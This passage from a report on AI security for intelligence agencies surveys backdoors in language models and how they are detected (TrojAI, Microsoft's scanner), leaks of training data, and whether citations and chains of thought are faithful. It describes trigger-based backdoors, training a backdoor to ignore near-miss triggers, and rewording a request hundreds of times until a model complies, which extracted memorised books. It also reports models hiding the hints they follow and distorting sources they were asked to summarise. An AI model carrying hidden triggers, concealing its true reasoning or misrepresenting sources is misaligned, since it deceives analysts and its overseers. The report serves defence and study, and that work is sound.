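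An attacker with access to the later stages of training needs much less poisoned data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, or 2 per cent, made the attack work on more than 90 per cent of prompts containing the trigger. A foreign service would need someone inside the developer or the contractor that labels the data to plant such examples, because it can't insert them by posting them on a website.

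In all these studies the hidden behaviour was simple. A foreign intelligence service would probably prefer a model that plays down reports about one of its government's ministries in a different way each time. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a behaviour that can't be reduced to a memorised string would last as well.

### What TrojAI found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced the TrojAI program in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The program aimed to determine whether a finished model contained a trojan, since an agency that buys a model often can't see the data it was trained on.

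NIST ran the tests with several partners. Research teams submitted detection programs, and the testers ran them on a hidden mixture of clean and trojaned models. Each program had to estimate the probability that a given model contained a trojan. The tests began with image classifiers in June 2020 and moved on to models that classify the tone of a text, answer questions, find objects in pictures and detect malicious files. Language models followed in April 2024. In two rounds later that year, teams had to remove trojans instead of finding them.

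The teams settled on two main methods. One, weight analysis, involves checking a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when there are known clean and trojaned models to compare. In a very large model, the traces of a trojan are too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to the trigger. Evasion looks for a change δ that alters the model's answer for one picture, whereas trigger inversion looks for a single small δ that produces the same wrong answer t for nearly every picture:

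find the smallest δ such that f(x + δ) = t for nearly all x

If a tiny patch makes a model classify every vehicle as a lorry, someone may have planted that weakness in the model. Searching for such patches was arguably the most successful method in the programme, but it takes a lot of computing. It also causes false alarms, because a model that nobody has tampered with can learn a bad shortcut, called a natural trojan, that a tiny patch can also trigger.

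An examiner then has to make sense of the patch. In a 2024 competition, a TrojAI team used image-generating AI to make recovered triggers easier to recognise. The team came second, although its results varied widely between triggers. When 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options, 85 per cent recognised a fork but only 3 per cent recognised an apple, which is worse than guessing.

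Text is harder to search for triggers because words can't change by small steps. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token triggers, so a program can't try them all and has to find clues that narrow the search.

Even so, the detectors could be very good. The testers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the April 2024 round, four teams scored 1, but that round included only trojans whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the testers tried those four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. An attacker might well accept an unreliable trigger if thousands of people use the model every day.

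Twelve models is a small sample, and an earlier round on question answering gave a different result. In that round, most of the detectors did almost as well on weak trojans as on strong ones, with a median drop of less than 0.05. We therefore can't say that weak trojans always go undetected, but a perfect score on strong ones doesn't guarantee a good score on weak ones.

Many detectors were also very sensitive to the settings testers had used to train the models, such as the number of passes through the data, and teams put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors for each round. A foreign service that tampered with a model would not disclose its settings. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, although the gains did not always carry over to new data.

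Removing a trojan was harder than finding one. According to Reese and colleagues, the available methods reduce the threat, but nobody can be certain that a repaired model is clean. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests one reason: in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly did not necessarily control what the model did next. Removing certain other features did suppress the triggered behaviour.

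TrojAI did not cover agents, models designed for long reasoning, or models with more than 7 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly 60 times that many. Reese and colleagues describe today's large language models as a "security crisis", because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a phrase.

### A scanner for language models

Microsoft published a scanner for finding backdoors in language models on 4 February 2026, twelve days after the date on TrojAI's report. It narrows the search by using three traits of backdoored models. They tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner can extract some of those examples. A trigger changes how the model weighs the parts of its prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find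 the exact string.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The backdoors all produced a fixed output, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The detection rate is good, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 20 per cent, a test of 13 clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing no false alarms. At that rate, an agency that scanned 1,000 clean models would have about 200 false alarms to investigate.

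An attacker can also train a model to ignore near misses, which would remove one of the scanner's clues. Backdoors already differ in whether near misses set them off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different detection method, applied to another model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. The method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. They would have given an investigator a strong hint about the trigger without revealing the behaviour it causes.

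Microsoft's scanner needs the model's weights, so an agency can't use it on a commercial model that runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier could run the scan instead, but the agency would have to trust the supplier to report the result accurately.

### Checking what comes from outside

Reese and colleagues write that it is impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public data and ready-made models it relies on. An organisation can still rule out some kinds of tampering. A model file may contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as somebody opens it, and conventional security scanners look for that. An engineer may also download a malicious file by mistake because its name differs from the right one by a single letter.

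The digital fingerprints that Vassilev and colleagues recommend for training data also work for model files. If the publisher also signs the fingerprint with a secret key, the agency can confirm who issued the file. But a signed model can still be poisoned, because the publisher may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

For that problem, the agency needs provenance, a record of which data and earlier models went into the new model and who trained it at each stage. If somebody discovers that a data set was poisoned, the agency can look up which of its models used it. The record won't reveal an unknown backdoor. Hu and colleagues argue that the origin of the earliest training data should count as part of an agent's security. That is sensible, though the record could list several billion web pages, too many for anyone to read.

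In the United States, the NSA set up an AI Security Center in late 2023 to help protect AI in national security systems and the defence industry. The center works with companies and universities to study weaknesses in AI systems, and develops and promotes good security practice. The Next Wave says that the owners of national security systems must make sure a model protects privacy and civil liberties, whether the government, a contractor or a commercial partner built it. It would make sense for the owners to check every model for tampering too, and to treat a contractor's assurance as only part of the evidence, because their agency will rely on the model.

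TrojAI's report recommends that organisations have models tested before they go into critical use, either by a certification body or by a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. A red team is unlikely to guess a secret trigger, so it could more usefully plant a backdoor in a copy of the agency's model and see whether the agency's own checks find it. That would show how far to trust those checks, at least against backdoors like the ones the team planted.

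Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues think it more practical to monitor and restrict what an agent does, much as David C advises for prompt injection. Those limits don't stop a model from writing a misleading summary. To catch one, the agency could have another company's model summarise the same documents and have a person check the differences. This would work less well if both companies had trained their models on the same poisoned web pages.

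### Losing a supplier

An agency can also lose access to a model. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Government Executive, the Defense Department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and the White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out its tools. By 9 April Anthropic had gone to court over the move. In his speech on AI coworkers that day, the CIA's Michael Ellis did not name Anthropic but said the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of AI and wanted several suppliers.

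The dispute was reportedly about the terms of use, although the phrase "supply chain risk" may suggest tampering. Ellis attributed the risk to companies, but in this case the government ordered agencies to stop using the tools. The cause makes little difference to an analyst who loses a drafting assistant, and having several suppliers makes sense in either case.

Models from different suppliers aren't interchangeable. A threshold that gives few false alarms with one model may give many with another, and prompts that staff have refined over a year may not work as well with a new model. The agency would also have to restart any tests for hidden instructions or backdoors, probably in a hurry. To switch safely, it would need to have tested the replacement in advance, and it would have to vet each extra supplier's data, contractors and staff.

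An agency could instead download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and keep them on its own computers. Nobody could then switch the model off remotely, and the agency could scan the weights. But anyone can modify and republish such a model, so knowing where a copy came from matters even more.

### Are the methods still brittle?

Matheny said in January 2020 that current methods were "brittle", and on the public evidence that is still largely true. Defenders have since made real progress on trojans, and can now often find a strong, fixed backdoor in a small or medium-sized model if they have its weights. But some of the best detectors fell from perfect scores to close to chance when the triggers became less reliable, and nobody has shown that the detectors work on models as large as the commercial ones that agencies want to use.

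Attackers also have more opportunities than they did in 2020, when the typical worry was a classifier that mislabelled a picture. An agent with a backdoor can run a program on somebody's computer, and much of its training text comes from websites where attackers can add text. However, researchers planted all the language-model backdoors described here, so these cases show that such attacks are possible but not how often foreign services carry them out.

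TrojAI partly provided the joint effort that Matheny wanted the national laboratories to lead. Testers from NIST, Sandia National Laboratories, Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon worked on shared sets of models for several years. The programme has now finished. Reese and colleagues write that it feels as if it is "ending too soon", though they expect other IARPA and Pentagon research programmes to continue the work.

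## How a model can leak secret data

An agency can keep planted documents and backdoors out of its AI system and still lose secrets through the system's answers. A model can sometimes reproduce parts of the text it was trained on. If that text was secret, the model's parameter file contains some of it, so the agency has to guard the model as closely as the documents.

This became a practical problem in March 2026, when the Pentagon was planning to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified material such as surveillance reports, in accredited data centres. Until then, commercial language models could read classified documents in Pentagon systems but not learn from them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which cites MIT Technology Review. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that such a model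 might give an operative's name to military users without the right clearance, according to the Greek article *Πεντάγωνο* on myportal.gr. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* considers a leak to the public unlikely, because the Pentagon's systems have no internet access. The model is therefore more likely to reveal a secret to another military user, though a foreign service may have recruited that user.

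Secrets can leak in four main ways:

| Leak | What the attacker learns | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | The wording of a training document | Access to the model and, usually, the text just before the secret |
| Membership inference | Whether a particular document was in the training data | The document, a measure of how probable the model finds it and, for the strongest attacks, similar models to compare |
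| Model inversion | Features of the training data, such as a face | The model's parameters, or enough queries to build a copy |
| Unrestricted retrieval | Documents above the user's clearance | An ordinary account and a question |

### Verbatim memorisation

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens of known training text and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get whole books out of four commercial models. They gave each model the opening of a book, told it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They recovered 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not comply until they had tried 258 garbled versions of the instruction, but then produced 95.8 per cent.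 GPT-4.1 took 5,179 versions and produced only 4 per cent. Training a model to refuse therefore does not reliably protect a secret, because an attacker can keep rewording the request.

Those figures are for an extremely famous book. Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10 per cent or less in most of their experiments, and a secret report has far fewer copies than Harry Potter. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured how much the number of copies matters. A model called Comma correctly continued passages that occurred once in its training data in 0.9 per cent of attempts. The rate was 48.5 per cent for passages that occurred ten or more times, although there were only 26 of them. For another model, OLMo 3, the rates were 0.2 and 2.8 per cent.

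If the 0.9 per cent rate applied to a model trained on a million passages, each occurring once, an attacker who knew how every passage began could extract about 9,000 of them. Intelligence reports also quote one another, so a sentence about an agent may appear in dozens of them. Removing copies before training should help, but perhaps less with names and numbers. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail occurred in the training data was a poor predictor of whether it leaked.

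*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who can only send the model questions, and who knows the words before an email address or telephone number but not the address or number itself. Someone inside an agency could easily be in that position, because many official reports follow a template.

A small classified collection may be riskier than a large one. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly a million pages of plain text. In the paper's experiments, models memorised data until they reached capacity. As the data grew further, they began to learn general patterns and memorised less.

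### Membership inference

Suppose a foreign ministry fears that American intelligence has stolen one of its telegrams. If the ministry could confirm that an American model had trained on the telegram, it would know it had a leak and could start looking for the spy. It would not need to extract the text from the model, because it already has a copy.

The attack relies on the model's loss, which is low when the model assigns a text a high probability. A low loss alone does not show that the model was trained on the telegram, because a telegram full of stock diplomatic phrases would have a low loss anyway. In the strongest attacks, the attacker trains many similar models, some with the telegram and some without, and checks which group's losses on the telegram the target model's loss resembles.

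For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to test how well an attacker can tell whether a text was in a model's training data. They scored the attack on the scale that TrojAI's testers used for detectors, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When models of various sizes were trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the attack never reached 0.7. Against the largest model, with about a billion parameters, it scored 0.553.

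Simpler attacks, which don't use the comparison models, often do no better than guessing. Hayes and colleagues cite several studies on this, including *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), which IARPA partly funded. Some studies had reported scores of about 0.8, but they compared training texts with texts written later, so the attacks may have detected only the difference in date.

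The foreign ministry would also struggle to build good comparison models without the agency's other reports. But the agency would probably add its classified reports to a finished model and train on them several times, and both choices could make the attack easier. Hayes and colleagues found that texts seen late in training tended to be easier to identify, and that showing a small model each text twice raised the attack's score from 0.620 to 0.744. The agency would also have to test for memorisation separately, because the researchers found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and how easily the attack identified it.

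### Model inversion and SAILS

Model inversion is easiest to understand with a face classifier. Suppose an agency trains one to recognise 200 foreign officers. An attacker starts with a grey picture, sees how strongly the classifier associates it with officer 17, and keeps changing the picture to raise that score:

find the x that makes f₁₇(x) as large as possible

The picture may eventually show recognisable features of the officer, although the attacker has never seen his photograph. The search is much faster if the attacker has the model's parameters, because he can calculate which changes will help. Without them, he can train a copy on the model's answers and run the search on the copy. *PrivacyRaven* (2021), by Trail of Bits, describes a privacy-testing tool that uses this approach.

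IARPA created the Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS) programme to defend against both model inversion and membership inference. According to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program*, the programme was to run from November 2019 to December 2021 and cover speech, text and images. Research teams had to consider both attackers who knew almost nothing about the model and attackers who knew everything about it, and their defences were not allowed to make the model much slower or less accurate. In a talk, Kegelmeyer (2019), of Sandia National Laboratories, listed six ways training data can leak and called the set of ideas for preventing them "distressingly shallow".

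The announcement gives only aims, so it doesn't show how well the defences worked. SAILS was also due to end eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so IARPA planned it before language models became the obvious place to look for leaks.

### Retrieval beyond a user's clearance

A retrieval system can leak secrets that its model never learned. Suppose the search program can read an agency's whole document store, but the analyst using it is cleared only to the secret level. She asks about a port, perhaps innocently, and the program finds a top-secret cable, which the model summarises for her.

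Telling the model to keep the cable secret is not enough to protect it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers told eight commercial models to protect a secret number while answering harmless, unrelated questions, then tried to work out the number from the answers. With stronger versions of the attack, they extracted full Social Security numbers from a realistic AI agent.

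Ordinary software should therefore check the analyst's permissions before any text reaches the model. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) compared software that enforces permissions with a language model that judges whether each action is safe. The software stopped all seven types of attack on all 20 tasks, while five types got past the language model at least some of the time. The researchers tested their own system, but the result fits David C's advice to let ordinary software set the limits.

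### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model. During training, developers cap each record's influence on the parameters and add random noise. Let D and D′ be two collections of training data that differ by one record, and let M be the training procedure. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

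Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with the record as without it. If the foreign ministry thought there was a 50 per cent chance that its telegram was in the training data, even a perfect attack could raise that to only 73 per cent. If it started at 1 per cent, it could get to about 2.7. (Most practical versions also allow a tiny probability, δ, of exceeding the limit.)

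The noise makes the model less accurate, and training usually takes more computing. The guarantee also covers only a single record, so it weakens when several records contain the same fact. If 20 reports name the same agent, the limit for all 20 together is e^20, or about 485 million, which is too high to protect the agent.

Differential privacy is better suited to teaching a model general skills, such as translating a dialect, than to teaching it secrets. It ensures that the model would have turned out almost the same without any one report, so the model can't learn much that only that report contained. That is a problem if an agency wants the model to learn what is in its secret reports.

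### Separate models or a separate store

An agency could instead train a model for each classification level and let people use only the ones they have clearance for. This works even if a model reveals everything it has learned, because all its users are allowed to see the training data. But agencies also divide secrets into compartments, each open only to approved people. Ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations of access, which is too many to train a separate model for each.

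Adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a shared model, reduce the cost. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which has an adapter for each access level and combines them when someone asks a question. This could require ten adapters instead of 1,024 models. *Permit* (2026) objects that the upkeep still grows with the number of roles and permission levels. Adapters also keep data secret only if it is filed correctly. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system that uses a digital key to select the adapter, but acknowledges that the key does not control what the adapter has learned. If someone files a report in the wrong compartment before training, anyone with that compartment's key could extract it.

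The third option is to keep secrets out of the model's parameters and put them in a document store that checks permissions at every search. According to The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, companies serving American defence agencies are adopting this approach, which lets analysts retrieve only what their jobs require. An agency can delete a document from a store in seconds, but removing it reliably from a model generally means retraining the model.

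If secrets are kept in a document store instead of the training data, every document needs the right permissions, and the model never picks up the vocabulary and habits of classified reporting. Adding a document store doesn't fix a model that has already learned secrets. As *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) points out, a passage can still leak if the model remembers it even with retrieved documents in its prompt.

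### One top-secret document

American agencies have another reason to prefer retrieval. The intelligence community's directive on AI, ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires each agency's chief AI officer to decide whether a system has "the reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" classified data it has been exposed to. If so, its outputs by default take the highest classification and the most restrictive handling rules of all that data. Otherwise, staff classify its outputs as if a person had written them.

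Suppose an agency trains a model on a million newspaper articles about shipping and one top-secret report from an agent in a harbour authority. The report's markings forbid sharing it with foreign governments. The chief AI officer decides that the model might reproduce the report. An analyst then asks the model to summarise three newspaper articles about the Cartagena fire, and every sentence in the summary comes from those articles. The summary is still top secret by default, because the rule applies the highest marking in the training data, however many newspaper articles the data includes. She can't send it to the foreign port that needs the warning, although the same words would have been unclassified if she had written them herself.

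Staff can give a summary a lower marking if established classification guidance supports it, but somebody has to check. At ten minutes each, checking 200 summaries a day would take over 33 hours, more than four people's working days. The checkers would also need to know what the top-secret report said to recognise its contents in a summary, so more people would have to see it. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon is launching a pilot that uses AI to manage classification. Such software might speed up the checking, but it could release the secret if it set a marking too low.

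Without checking each summary, nobody knows whether it contains the agent's name. That is a reason to mark every summary top secret, though doing so looks excessive if the model would repeat the report less than 1 per cent of the time. The directive sets no figure for "reasonable potential" and leaves the guidelines to the intelligence community's chief AI officer. It also refers to data that an "authorized recipient" exposed the system to, which seems to exclude leaked documents that a commercial model picked up from the web. Without that phrase, an agency might have to treat many commercial models as secret from the day it bought them.

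Suppose the agency instead trains the model only on the newspaper articles and puts the agent's report in a store that checks users' permissions. When the analyst asks about the fire, the program retrieves three newspaper articles, and the summary can be unclassified. If she has the clearance and asks what the harbour authority is planning, the program retrieves the report, and the answer should be marked top secret. The agency can classify each answer according to the documents retrieved for it.

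This depends on what "exposed" means. The directive defines AI as a whole system, so a strict reader could argue that the assistant has been exposed to every document it has retrieved. To rebut that, the agency would need to show that the model's parameters don't change in use and that nothing carries over from one session to the next, which it couldn't show for an assistant that remembered earlier conversations. The assistant must also run on computers approved for the most sensitive data it handles, so somebody still has to move the unclassified summary off a top-secret network.

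Software also cannot always set the marking by copying the highest label among the retrieved documents. Several unclassified facts can reveal a secret when combined, which is why the directive tells officials to consider "classification by compilation". An assistant that is good at connecting facts from different documents will create this problem more often.

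## Ways to find out how a model reached its conclusion

A model that nobody has tampered with can still reach its conclusion for a bad reason, as did the classifiers that learned to associate cows with grass. To catch this, an analyst needs a faithful explanation, one that identifies what produced the output. Plausible explanations are much easier to get, because a language model will write one for any answer, including a wrong one.

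### DARPA's programme and genetic algorithms

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took up the problem before ODNI wrote its AI strategy. It formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015, began four years of research in 2017 and finished in 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*. David Gunning, the programme's manager, told AFCEA, a defence communications association, that one of its two areas was supporting an analyst and the other was autonomous vehicles and similar systems. Besides models that could explain themselves, DARPA wanted good ways of displaying the explanations and a better understanding of the psychology behind them, according to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*.

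Gunning's (2017) slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list questions that a user should be able to ask an AI system. They include "Why did you do that?", which is about a single output, and "When do you fail?", which is about many outputs, so an explanation that answers one may not help answer the other. The XAI programme ended the year before ChatGPT came out, but Gunning's questions also apply to language models.

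Jana Eggers found genetic algorithms easier to trace than neural networks. Programmers still use genetic algorithms to search for good designs, but they have not displaced neural networks. A genetic algorithm starts with many random candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the best, and makes new candidates by combining and slightly altering those. An engineer can save every generation and trace a solution's ancestry, but the ancestry explains how the solution arose, not why it flags a particular query. An auditor can read the solution itself if it is a formula with five terms, but if it is the weights of a neural network, it is as hard to interpret as any other neural network.

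### Models simple enough to read

The surest way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model whose whole calculation a person can follow, because the calculation itself is then the explanation. For example, a query classifier could be a points system that adds a set number of points if the reason given is vague and another set number if the search covers ten years of messages.

The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Matheny's remark to Defense One about accurate neural networks was a version of it.

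A well-known medical case supports both sides. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate, but one of the readable models contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. The rule arose because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than other patients. A hospital that used it to decide whom to send home might have killed people. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it, so the researchers gave up its extra accuracy for safety and did not use it on patients. In 2015, Rich Caruana of Microsoft and his colleagues returned to the problem with a better kind of readable model, which adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features. It was about as accurate as the complex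 models they compared it with, and doctors could plot each score and remove the ones that made no sense.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth when the data already come as meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. One of her examples was a list of three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts, at predicting whether people would be arrested again. This is good evidence that a formula can be kept secret needlessly, but weaker evidence that simple models match the best complex ones, because COMPAS was never very accurate.

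Except for the written reasons, records of queries are the kind of data Rudin had in mind. The NSA could therefore measure the trade-off between accuracy and readability by training both kinds of model on the same audited queries. If a neural network put 80 violations in the auditors' top 500 and a points system put 76 there, choosing the points system would mean four fewer violations in that list. I would be surprised if most overseers thought that too great a loss for a model they could read.

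The objection is right about newspaper articles and satellite pictures. Nobody has a points system that can translate Spanish or recognise a launcher from its pixels, so an agency that wants those abilities has to use models it can't read and try to explain them afterwards.

### Dividing a score among the features

Feature attribution divides a complex classifier's score among its inputs without changing the classifier. The best-known method uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's joint winnings among its members.

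Let v(S) be the classifier's score when it has only the features in the set S. Add the features one at a time, and note how much the score changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over every possible order of arrival. With n features in all, that comes to

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

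In an invented example, the classifier has flagged a query with two features. Feature A is a vague written reason, and feature B is a search that covers ten years of messages. The score is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.80 with both.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B, then A | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.30 |

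The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither. One attraction of the method is that the values account for the whole difference.

Neither the vague reason nor the long search does much alone. If their effects simply added up, the score with both would be 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.10, or 0.40. The other 0.40 comes from the combination. The Shapley values split it equally between A and B without showing that it exists, so an auditor who sees only "A 0.40, B 0.30" will probably conclude that the vague reason is bad by itself and the long search is nearly as bad.

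A different classifier could give 0.50 for A alone, 0.40 for B alone and the same 0.10 and 0.80 for neither and both. Its Shapley values would also be 0.40 and 0.30, though its features don't interact. Suppose the agency flags any query that scores above 0.45. If the analyst narrows her search to one month, the first classifier's score falls to 0.30 and the query is no longer flagged, but the second's falls only to 0.50 and the query stays flagged. Both classifiers have the same Shapley values, so she can't use them to work out what to fix. Software can report the interactions separately, but 20 features make 190 pairs, not counting groups of three.

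The quality of the values also depends on v. Every query has a date range, so the program can't simply remove that feature. It has to substitute something, usually the date ranges of other queries, and choosing different queries gives different Shapley values. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 sets to score, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. Eggers complained in 2020 that making neural networks transparent takes a lot of computing power, which is a fair criticism of methods like this.

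Within those limits, a Shapley value accurately measures how the score responds to changes in the inputs. It doesn't show whether the classifier should respond that way, so an auditor still has to decide whether a vague reason and a long search break the rules.

### Citations that are correct but not faithful

A language model that summarises fifty articles can cite a source for each sentence, and a person or a second model can then read both to judge whether the source supports the sentence. The tester should report two rates, the share of citations that support their sentences and the share of sentences that are fully supported. If a summary has ten sentences and twelve citations, and nine of the citations support their sentences and seven of the sentences have full support, the rates are 75 per cent and 70 per cent. The second rate is necessary because a model could score 100 per cent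 on the first by citing a source only for the easiest sentence.

Neither rate reveals omissions. The summary checker that the NSA and its partners are developing may help a little, because its display also leaves unmarked the parts of the sources that the summary didn't use, according to The Next Wave. An analyst could skim those parts for a report that contradicts the others, if the search program had found it.

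A citation can also mislead when the source supports the claim, because the model may not have got the claim from that source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. The model produces a statement from what it learned in training, then attaches a document that happens to agree. In the paper's experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations lacked faithfulness, meaning that the model had not relied on the cited document.

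That was their worst result, and a later experiment found a lower rate. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control that they considered missing from the earlier method and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. None did better than the model it was trained from, and one did slightly worse. This makes sense, since the reward for a correct answer is the same whether or not the citation is faithful.

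If one in seven citations is unfaithful, a summary with 20 citations would contain about three unfaithful ones. If the citations are independent, the chance that all 20 are faithful is (6/7)^20, or about 5 per cent.

When a cited article supports a single fact, it often doesn't matter whether the model got the fact from that article. But suppose a model picked up a false claim about a laboratory from copied propaganda during training, then found one poorly sourced article that agreed and cited it. The analyst would see a claim with a source and have no reason to suspect that the model would have made the claim without the article.

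To check for faithfulness, an analyst has to change the sources and run the model again. If the cited article reports three injured workers, the analyst can change it to five. If the new summary still gives three, the number came from another article or from the model's training. Deleting the article is simpler but can fail when two articles contain the same claim. Deleting either one changes nothing, so the test gives both a contribution of zero, although deleting both would remove the claim. Shapley values handle this better because they give each article half the credit. But with forty copies of one agency story, each gets a fortieth, and one reporter's claim looks like forty small contributions. Grouping the copies by origin and then deleting a whole group at a time works better.

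### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many language models now write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps appear to show how the model reached its conclusion, but they do so only some of the time.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought were faithful by planting hints. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, recorded its answer, and asked again with a hint that pointed to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, the hint had presumably caused the change and should have appeared in a faithful chain of thought. It did so only 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness. When models were trained further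 to exploit hints, their chains of thought included this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of those cases, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

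How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9 per cent of the time, and a reminder that they had supposedly given the same answer before only 35.5 per cent of the time. This is a problem for intelligence work, because an analyst's prompt is unlikely to contain a stolen answer key but may well contain the agency's previous assessment or a senior officer's opinion. If the model simply follows those, it is least likely to acknowledge doing so in its written reasoning.

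These percentages depend a good deal on how the researcher defines "acknowledge". Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that his hints were more explicit, his definition was broader, or the model had changed. He used another AI model as the judge, with no human labelling. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automatic judges to the same 10,276 chains of thought and got overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. The ranking of some models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B coming seventh of twelve with one of Young's judges and first with another. An agency should therefore not choose between two models because one scored ten points higher in a faithfulness test.

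Which text the analyst sees also matters. By a rough count of key words, the models Young tested referred to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero, so an analyst whose software displayed only the final answer would have missed every reference to the hint.

Hints in exam questions are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard tests with nothing planted in the questions. An analyst can check for one sign the paper describes by asking the model whether the port closed before the fire, then asking separately whether the fire started before the port closed. If the model answers yes to both and gives a fluent argument each time, at least one of the arguments should not be trusted.

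Models may also distort hostile sources when summarising them. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined what three older models wrote when told to represent "opposing" sources faithfully, presumably ones at odds with what the models had learned to accept. In 65.1 per cent of a Claude Sonnet model's chains of thought, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then represented it unfaithfully. GPT-4o mostly changed the content without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful much more often. Claude's behaviour would fail an analyst of Russian propaganda, who would ask what a source claims and get something milder, even though the reasoning would look responsible to someone who hadn't seen the instruction. She could at least discover the change by reading Claude's reasoning, which she couldn't do with GPT-4o.

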